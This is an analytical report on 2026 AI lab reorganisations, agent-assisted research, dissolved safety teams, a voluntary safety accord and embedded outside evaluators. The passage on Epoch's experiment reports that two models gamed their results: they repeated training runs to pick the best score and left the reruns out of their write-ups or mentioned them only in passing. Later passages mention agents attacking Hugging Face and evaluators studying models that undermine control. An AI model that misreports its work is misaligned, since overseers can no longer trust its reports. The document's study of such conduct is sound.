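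Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind from day to day. Hassabis's note supports this, since he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". If so, Kavukcuoglu oversaw the delayed flagship and is now in charge of fixing the delay, with more authority and one fewer manager above him.

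Other observers were less relaxed:

- Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out among the top managers. She saw Hassabis as a scientist who had never seemed at ease with the commercial side of his job.
- Cade Metz of The New York Times thought that venture capital and the chance to run his own company had drawn Dean away, and asked why Google kept losing such people.
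- Arjun Kharpal of CNBC saw a turn towards making money from AI and away from speculative projects.

The Week's *Google* (2026) collected these three opinions. Counterpoint Research, which analyses technology markets, agreed with Kharpal and described a research laboratory turned into a "P&L", a unit that managers judge by its profit and loss. The blogger John Gruber (2026) found the word "momentum" in a tenth of Pichai's sentences and suspected that a company with real momentum would mention it less.

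The falling-out is only a suspicion, and both men's notes were warm, though such notes usually are. The commercial explanation has more evidence behind it but is easy to overstate, because Kavukcuoglu made his name in research and DeepMind had already been responsible for the Gemini app since October 2024. The better evidence for it is that Hassabis is putting more of his time into drug discovery in a separate company and Dean is pursuing scientific discovery in a start-up. Both kinds of work can continue, but neither will have a champion at the head of DeepMind when Kavukcuoglu allocates chips. AlphaFold's standing at DeepMind in 2023 owed a good deal to having the support of the person in charge.

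Alphabet's shares fell between 4% and 5% that day. Large technology shares often move by 1% or 2% for no particular reason, so this was a real reaction, though not an extreme one. It's hard to say which news investors were reacting to, because they learned on the same day that Hassabis was stepping back, that Dean was leaving, and that Pichai thought Gemini's leadership needed changing just before an important release.

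Google had released Gemini 4 by the end of October, and it ranked below five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. This is weak evidence for or against Kavukcuoglu's promotion, because Hassabis had already mentioned Gemini 4 in his August note and its main training run must have begun well before then. The first model that Kavukcuoglu plans from the start under the new arrangement will be better evidence. Counterpoint Research thinks Google is behind more commercially than technically, and expects to judge the leadership change by sales to businesses as well as by the model.

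### OpenAI's robotics researchers join the general teams

OpenAI made a smaller change that autumn. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on 13 November that the company had closed its separate robotics team. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the larger product organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The decision was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a leading robotics conference in Austin that week, though it was empty when Fortune visited.

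OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said that there was too little data from robots and that other methods offered a more efficient path to general intelligence. The company focused on language models instead. It built a new robotics team in 2024 and worked with the start-up Figure on models for humanoid robots until February 2025, when Figure ended the partnership to develop its own models.

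At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected to build robotics on video-generating models like Sora. To make a convincing video of a falling glass, such a model has to learn something about how glasses fall, and a robot could use that knowledge. Researchers then connected GPT-6 Astra, a general model, directly to robots and found that it could already do some tasks surprisingly well.

A general model can control a robot in a simple loop. It receives an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, chooses an action or writes a few lines of code that call the robot's built-in movements, and then looks at the next picture to see what happened. Most of the knowledge it needs, such as what a dishwasher is and that cups go in upside down, comes from the billions of pages and images it was trained on rather than from robots. This partly makes up for the shortage of robot data that defeated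 the first team.

A walking robot has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second, while a large model may take a second or more to answer, so a smaller, faster program usually handles the movements. Someone also has to build the robot's hands, which is probably why OpenAI kept its hardware staff. The company still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027.

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change as a sign that OpenAI now regards robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as one more use of general intelligence, like coding or legal work. Yann LeCun left Meta believing nearly the opposite, that systems trained mainly on text will never understand the physical world well enough. If general models keep getting better at controlling robots, his case for a separate kind of model weakens.

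### Absorbing a problem or saving money

A firm that closes a specialist team because a general method now covers its problem should behave differently from one that closes it to save money, even though the team disappears from the organisation chart in both cases.

| | Problem absorbed | Closed to save money | OpenAI's robotics team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Carry on with the problem in a general team | Leave, or move to unrelated work | Moved to the main research team |
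| Equipment | The firm keeps using it | The firm sells or stores it | Humanoid robot still in development |
| Reason given | A particular technical result | Costs or priorities | GPT-6 Astra could control robots |
| Compute for the problem | Steady or rising | Falling | Not public |

Most of these changes fit the pattern of absorption. By contrast, Meta cut its protein team in a round of layoffs, without having found a general model that could predict protein structures as well. Alphabet's closure of Everyday Robots in 2023 falls between the two. Some staff and technology moved to Google Research, but the decision came with 12,000 job cuts.

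OpenAI did have reasons to save money. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, was trying to close a funding round, and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Sam Altman had told staff in 2025 to give up "side quests". But OpenAI kept the robotics staff, and cutting their pay would have made almost no difference to its losses. If there were 100 of them at $1 million a year each, which is a guess, they would have cost $100 million a year, less than the company was losing in a day.

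Compute is a more plausible saving. OpenAI had dropped Sora partly to free computing power for products more likely to make money, which also meant dropping the models its roboticists had planned to build on. The technical and financial reasons are therefore partly linked. Without Sora, a general model was the obvious thing left to try, and OpenAI was fortunate that it worked.

When they lost their separate team, the roboticists also lost a leader who could ask for chips on their behalf. Inside the main research team, robotics has to compete with every other use of GPT-6, and the people who design the hardware now report to a different executive. If OpenAI misses its 2027 demonstration and nobody is clearly responsible, it will look as though the company abandoned robotics when it absorbed the team.

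### What agents do for OpenAI's researchers

If general models can take over the work of a specialist team, they might also take over part of the work of building models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks from its employees without anyone intervening.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
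| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for users. Monitoring a run means noticing that a number has gone wrong and responding in one of a few known ways. Inference code has to be correct and very fast on a particular chip, and small mistakes have serious consequences.

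The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed during the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate while the models were also getting better.

In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year at that rate. When chips are scarce, the list price is a fair measure of what OpenAI gives up, because the chips could otherwise have served paying customers. The company's own costs are lower.

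Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending by this average is a little rough, but it gives about $420 for an agent's workday. A researcher who earns $2 million a year costs $8,000 a day, so the agent is much cheaper. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' use has recently been doubling about every month. Four more doublings would bring median spending to $9.6 million a year, more than almost any researcher's pay. Twelve would bring it to about $2.5 billion, so the growth will have to slow quite soon.

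In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. Respondents were giving an opinion about a hypothetical trade and did not have to name the colleagues they would lose.

Interviewees also complained about agents' poor judgement and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas for long.

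### A test of original research

OpenAI counts tasks that its researchers chose to hand over, so people had already decided which tasks were worth doing. The research group Epoch AI tried to test the whole research job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to invent a new training method.

They began with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a successful technique that people had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a good existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

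Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training. After allowing for the extra time and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%, and that seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported progress. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best result. Scores vary by chance between runs even when nothing has changed. Suppose a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of two runs will score about 0.6 points above the mean, the best of five about 1.2 and the best of ten about 1.5, so reporting only the best run can make the method look like a discovery. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its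 write-up, while Sol left its reruns out entirely.

One good objection to the comparison is that SDPO is a published success, and the great majority of ideas that people try in a laboratory never become one. Meta has said that hundreds of its ideas failed for each breakthrough. If Epoch had asked a single human researcher to match SDPO from scratch on the same budget, that person would probably have failed too. The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was also small. Meta's protein team once used 2,000 GPUs, which would get through that budget in 90 minutes.

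The follow-up tests are harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the work, and both seemed to have been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the best score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after some bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the original result, although a good researcher with the paper often could, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

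*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies of unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

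Measures of the whole process look better for AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising, and Claude provided some of the ratings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that measurement isn't getting easier.

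These results are compatible. A laboratory improves its models through thousands of small, checkable steps and a few original ideas. Agents can speed up the small steps a lot while adding little to the ideas.

### How many researchers does a laboratory need?

A success rate of 46% does not let a laboratory do without 46% of its researchers. Somebody has to describe each task to the agent and check what comes back, and has to do the work after all when the agent fails. If a task would take a person *H* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and describing and checking take *c* hours, then the researcher spends on average

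*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

hours on it. Delegation saves time only if *c* is less than *pH*. For a three-hour task, that limit was about 41 minutes in March and 83 minutes in October.

| Invented case | Half an hour to describe and check | One hour to describe and check |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour task, March | 6% less time | 10% more time |
| Three-hour task, October | 29% less time | 13% less time |
| Six-hour task, March | 5% less time | 4% more time |
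| Six-hour task, October | 27% less time | 18% less time |

With an hour of overhead, delegating these tasks wasted a researcher's time in March but saved a little by October. That may be why use grew so fast once the success rate passed a certain point. The calculation does not count the useful work that failed attempts often leave behind, so the gain could be larger. It would be smaller if researchers missed some of the failures.

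Epoch's experience suggests that noticing such failures can take a lot of work. Its staff had to go through the models' work to find the reruns, and a hurried manager reading the write-ups would have believed that both models had succeeded. OpenAI had a similar problem in mathematics after it released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can at least use a computer to check a formal proof, but researchers have no such program for checking whether an improvement in a training run will hold at a hundred times the scale.

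The evidence supports smaller teams for some jobs but not others. A laboratory probably needs fewer people to watch training runs overnight, and each engineer can handle more routine code. It still needs people who can choose between experiments, perhaps more than before. Even if agents let each researcher propose five times as many experiments, the laboratory won't have five times as many chips to run them on. A bad choice wastes compute that costs far more than the researcher's time.

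A laboratory might also use the extra capacity to do more research instead of cutting its staff. OpenAI spends little on researchers compared with computing, and its competitors are using agents too. Dismissing 20% of its researchers to make last year's progress for less money would be an odd decision for a company trying to stay ahead.

This could change soon. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and the models that Epoch tested without prior knowledge of SDPO were already out of date when the results appeared. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But a manager who cuts researchers now because of that trend loses them immediately, while the automated replacement would come later and might be delayed. Hiring fewer beginners is a more tempting hedge because nobody has to leave, but firms would later have fewer people who can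 judge agents' work well, since those who can do so today mostly learned by doing that work themselves.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors became less patient while these results were coming out. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Chipmakers did worse than the market, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

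Alphabet and Microsoft pay for chips mainly with earnings from their businesses and with borrowing, so lower share prices don't directly reduce what they can spend. OpenAI is more exposed, because it has to persuade investors to cover losses of more than $100 million a day. Investors were still funding AI, however, and Anthropic completed the largest stock-market flotation ever in the same month.

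The fall affects researchers' pay more quickly. For the award of $40 million in shares over four years, a firm charges $10 million a year against profit. If the share price drops by 12%, that charge stays the same, but the researcher receives shares worth only $8.8 million a year. Making up the difference over the whole award would cost the firm another $4.8 million. If it doesn't, a competitor can offer the researcher new shares at the lower price, which would gain from any recovery. A falling market can therefore make researchers harder to keep just when investors are asking the firm to spend less on them.

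The fall set off no obvious new round of reorganisations. Amazon and Meta kept releasing new models. The largest firms had announced their spending plans at the end of October, a few days before the worst of the selling, and will next update them in late January. Restructuring also takes time to plan. Meta's managers drew up Project OT in January 2026 and made the first cuts in May, so a firm that began planning in November would probably not announce anything until spring 2027.

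## Safety and ethics teams in reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

Some of the people whom firms move or dismiss in a reorganisation are employed to find faults in the firm's own models. Ethics teams look for harm to users and the public, such as biased answers. Safety teams study how a model could become dangerous, and many work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Both teams' advice may lead a firm to delay a product, so they find it hard to show managers what they have earned the firm.

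Between March 2023 and February 2026, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI dissolved five teams that worked on safety, ethics or the wider effects of AI. Most of the staff stayed at their firms.

| Team | Dissolved | Size | What happened to the staff | The firm's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Most moved in 2022; the last 7 or so lost their jobs | Other teams would do the work |
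| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not published | Most joined generative AI, some joined infrastructure | They would still support responsible AI across Meta |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | Moved to other teams; both leaders left | Safety work would focus on testing models in development |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not published | Moved to other teams; its leader left | Its leader wanted to work outside the industry |
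| OpenAI, mission alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Moved to other teams | Routine reorganisation |

### Microsoft and Meta, 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team turned the company's general principles for AI into advice on particular products. In 2020 it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023). Microsoft cut it to about seven people in October 2022, mostly by moving staff elsewhere. On 6 March 2023 it told the rest over Zoom that their team was closing, 80 Level reported. Their jobs were among the 10,000 that Satya Nadella had said in January he would cut.

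John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, had told the team in October that it was "evolving". He also described heavy pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) broke the story, Microsoft said its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Its statement praised the team's "trailblazing work" (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*).

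The pressure to release products explains Microsoft's closure of the team better than cost does. If each of the team's seven members cost $400,000 a year, which is a guess, Microsoft saved $2.8 million a year, less than its capital expenditure in an average hour of 2023. Before the closure, the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, could hurt artists by copying their styles. Former members said Microsoft launched a test version without the remedies they had proposed. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

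Meta had closed another such team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022. Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022) reported that the team had considered the possible downsides of new products. Meta moved its Responsible AI team to the Social Impact group in June 2022, when it distributed its AI teams among the product divisions, and split the team up in November 2023. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reported that most of the members went to the generative AI group.

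Meta's spokesman, Jon Carvill, said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* (2023). Moving staff from that team to the generative AI group had some logic, because the group was by then building the models most likely to cause trouble. But the staff now worked for managers whose main task was to release those models.

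### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, gave themselves four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than humans. They planned to have AI systems do much of the research. OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

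In December 2023 the team published results from experiments in which a weak model trained a much stronger one, to simulate people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The stronger model outperformed the weak one, but did not do as well as it did when trained on correct answers.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised compute. Instead, the team got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

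One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The table gives the team's share of OpenAI's total compute under each reading, assuming that OpenAI's chips could supply 100 units a year in July 2023 and that the total then doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
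|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. That is far too little under either of the first two readings, but it would have been on schedule under the third, which meant most of the compute could have arrived in a later year. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, before that year began.

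Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. He sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while another said the team had been short from the start.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI told the 25 or so remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

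Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each model. They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about controlling future ones. That choice is defensible, but it does not explain the missing compute, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in OpenAI if they criticised it. Still, six people agreed on the central point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

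OpenAI could have made its 20% compute promise much harder to break. No one was accountable if the team received less than it was promised. The natural choice was whoever allocated the company's chips, since that person could deliver them and would still have been there after Sutskever left. The team also needed a budget in GPU-hours for the whole four years. Without one, it had to compete for compute every quarter with teams that had products to release. Someone outside the team, such as a board committee, should also have received a regular count of the hours promised and delivered, so that the team and the company could at least agree on whether the team was getting its 20%.

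The refused requests indicate that the team could have used more of OpenAI's chips than it got. But a team of 25 might not have been able to use a fifth of them well in its first year, which would be a fair reason to start slowly.

### Two more OpenAI teams

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, leaving about 16 of some 30 people, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Individual departures can weaken a firm's safety work as much as formally closing a team, but firms do not announce them.

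The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI would distribute his team among other groups. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. His departure was friendlier than Leike's, but OpenAI again dissolved a team when its leader left.

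Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead OpenAI's mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". By Platformer's description, the team was closer to an internal advocate than to the safety laboratory suggested by the headline of Çıtak (2026), *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Its loss therefore probably mattered less to the company's safety research than the end of Superalignment did.

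### Should safety staff work in product teams?

Firms that spread their safety staff among product teams usually argue that this gives the staff more influence. A safety researcher who sits with the people building a model can object to a set of training data before the run starts, when it is still easy to change. Someone in a separate team may not see the model until a few weeks before release. Staff in a product team also learn how customers use a model and which safeguards engineers can build in time.

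Some evidence supports this view. According to Meta, Jerome Pesenti, then its head of AI, found in 2022 that a central organisation made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. That is one executive's experience, and it concerned AI in general more than safety. A more direct example is from 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing is sound.

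The main argument for a separate team is that product managers do not decide its members' pay and promotion. A manager with a launch date has little reason to reward someone who wants to postpone it. Product teams are also unlikely to fund research into systems that do not exist yet, which was the purpose of Superalignment. A separate team with a senior leader can take an objection to the chief executive or the board.

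*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, drew on interviews with staff responsible for ethics in technology firms. It found that they struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a launch, and had little to show managers who judged work by numbers. Frequent reorganisations made their work harder because they lost the contacts who told them what other teams were building. Spreading ethics staff among product teams gives them new contacts, but they may lose those too in the next reorganisation.

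Better statistics exist for banks, though banking is a rather different business. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks with strong, independent risk managers before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. An earlier study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that bank shares did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Careful banks may have chosen both stronger risk managers and safer loans, so neither study proves that the reporting line made the difference.

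Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI safety teams that work inside development groups with those that report separately. A firm can combine the two arrangements, as many banks do, by having risk staff work beside the people they check but report to someone else. When Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into the generative AI group, they worked more closely with developers but no longer had a separate reporting line.

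### Teams that grew

Google DeepMind's safety researchers gained staff and senior support in the reorganisations from 2023. The company's AGI safety and alignment team grew by 39% in 2023, the year of the merger with Google Brain, and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, according to Rohin Shah and two colleagues there. It nearly doubled in size over that period. In early 2024 the company also moved the team into a larger safety organisation under Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave the researchers a senior ally, as Demis Hassabis did for AlphaFold.

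In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up a team that checked new projects against the company's AI principles. That April, Sundar Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models. Unlike Meta's, they still existed as teams after the move.

Microsoft said in its first transparency report on responsible AI, in May 2024, that the number of people doing this work had grown from 350 to more than 400, over half of them full-time. This supports its 2023 claim that investment was rising, although many of the people counted also have other duties. A firm can increase its safety staff and still lose the only group independent enough to object to a particular product.

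OpenAI's preparedness team tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024 but kept the team, and in December 2025 it advertised for a new head at a salary of $555,000. Unlike Superalignment's research, which had no release deadline, the team's tests were part of the process for releasing each model, so somebody else would have had to run them if OpenAI had closed the team.

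Some of the lost expertise also moved to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar research there.

### The White House accord

Six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

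1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

On 3 December the firms met the government's AI task force and agreed on dates. SpaceX took part as the owner of xAI.

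| Deadline | What each firm should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for its safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

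The commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new legal requirements and the firms set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The commitment to a board meeting is also only an aim, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

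The accord would do little to stop a firm from dissolving a safety team. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' promise to "empower an internal team", but the published commitments set no minimum size, budget or lifespan for that team. A firm could give the job to an existing compliance group. It could also close every other safety team, because the required team only has to check controls. Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness gave advice and mission alignment promoted a goal, so OpenAI could have dissolved all three without breaking the accord. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple did not sign it.

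The board committee offers more protection. If the head of the checking team reports to independent directors, a chief executive who wants to dissolve the team will probably have to explain why. OpenAI already has such a committee. In September 2024 the company gave directors led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, the power to delay a model's release on safety grounds. A stronger accord would require the committee to approve any cut to the team in advance, and would specify a budget that the auditor could check. The firms could still add these terms to the minimum standards they must produce by the end of January.

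### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies before the December deadlines. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they assess.

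METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

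The first assessment under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later. Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence, saying the details could help other developers move faster, but the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

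Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people in the field. On 16 November, the company named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

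Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme might well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's promise.

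Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was as vague as the 20% promise, because he did not say which employee's level of access he meant. This time, though, the promise was made to people at other organisations. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly describe the limits on its work, so a shortfall should become known within months, whereas Superalignment's lack of compute became public only after its leaders had resigned.

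Outside assessors can't replace a safety team. Their visits are short, they check other people's work, and they have no power to stop a release. They also depend on employees to tell them what they have overlooked. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the researchers said their contact with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

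Outsiders can't tell from these statements who was right. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee who shares them without permission may deserve to be dismissed. But the researchers warned that their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If that is true, the assessors who arrived in November will learn less from the staff they are allowed to interview.

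## What a reorganisation reveals about strategy and competition

Firms usually give one reason for a reorganisation, most often focus or speed, but at least five reasons could explain why a firm cuts staff while spending more on AI. Each implies something different about who loses their job and what happens next.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is true | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
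|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for compute | Firms with the largest bills cut most, and the savings matter to profit | Meta, May 2026 | Apple, December 2025 |
| Faster decisions | Managers and approvals go, and work then speeds up | Amazon, October 2025 | Meta, October 2025 |
| A change of research direction | Cuts follow the subject of the work, however little it costs | Meta's protein team, 2023 | Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory, 2014 |
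| AI doing the work | Cuts fall where AI agents do best, and output holds up | Meta, May 2026, in part | OpenAI, 2026 |
| A message to investors or recruits | Managers publicise the cuts and time them for an audience | Google, January 2023 | xAI, September 2025 |

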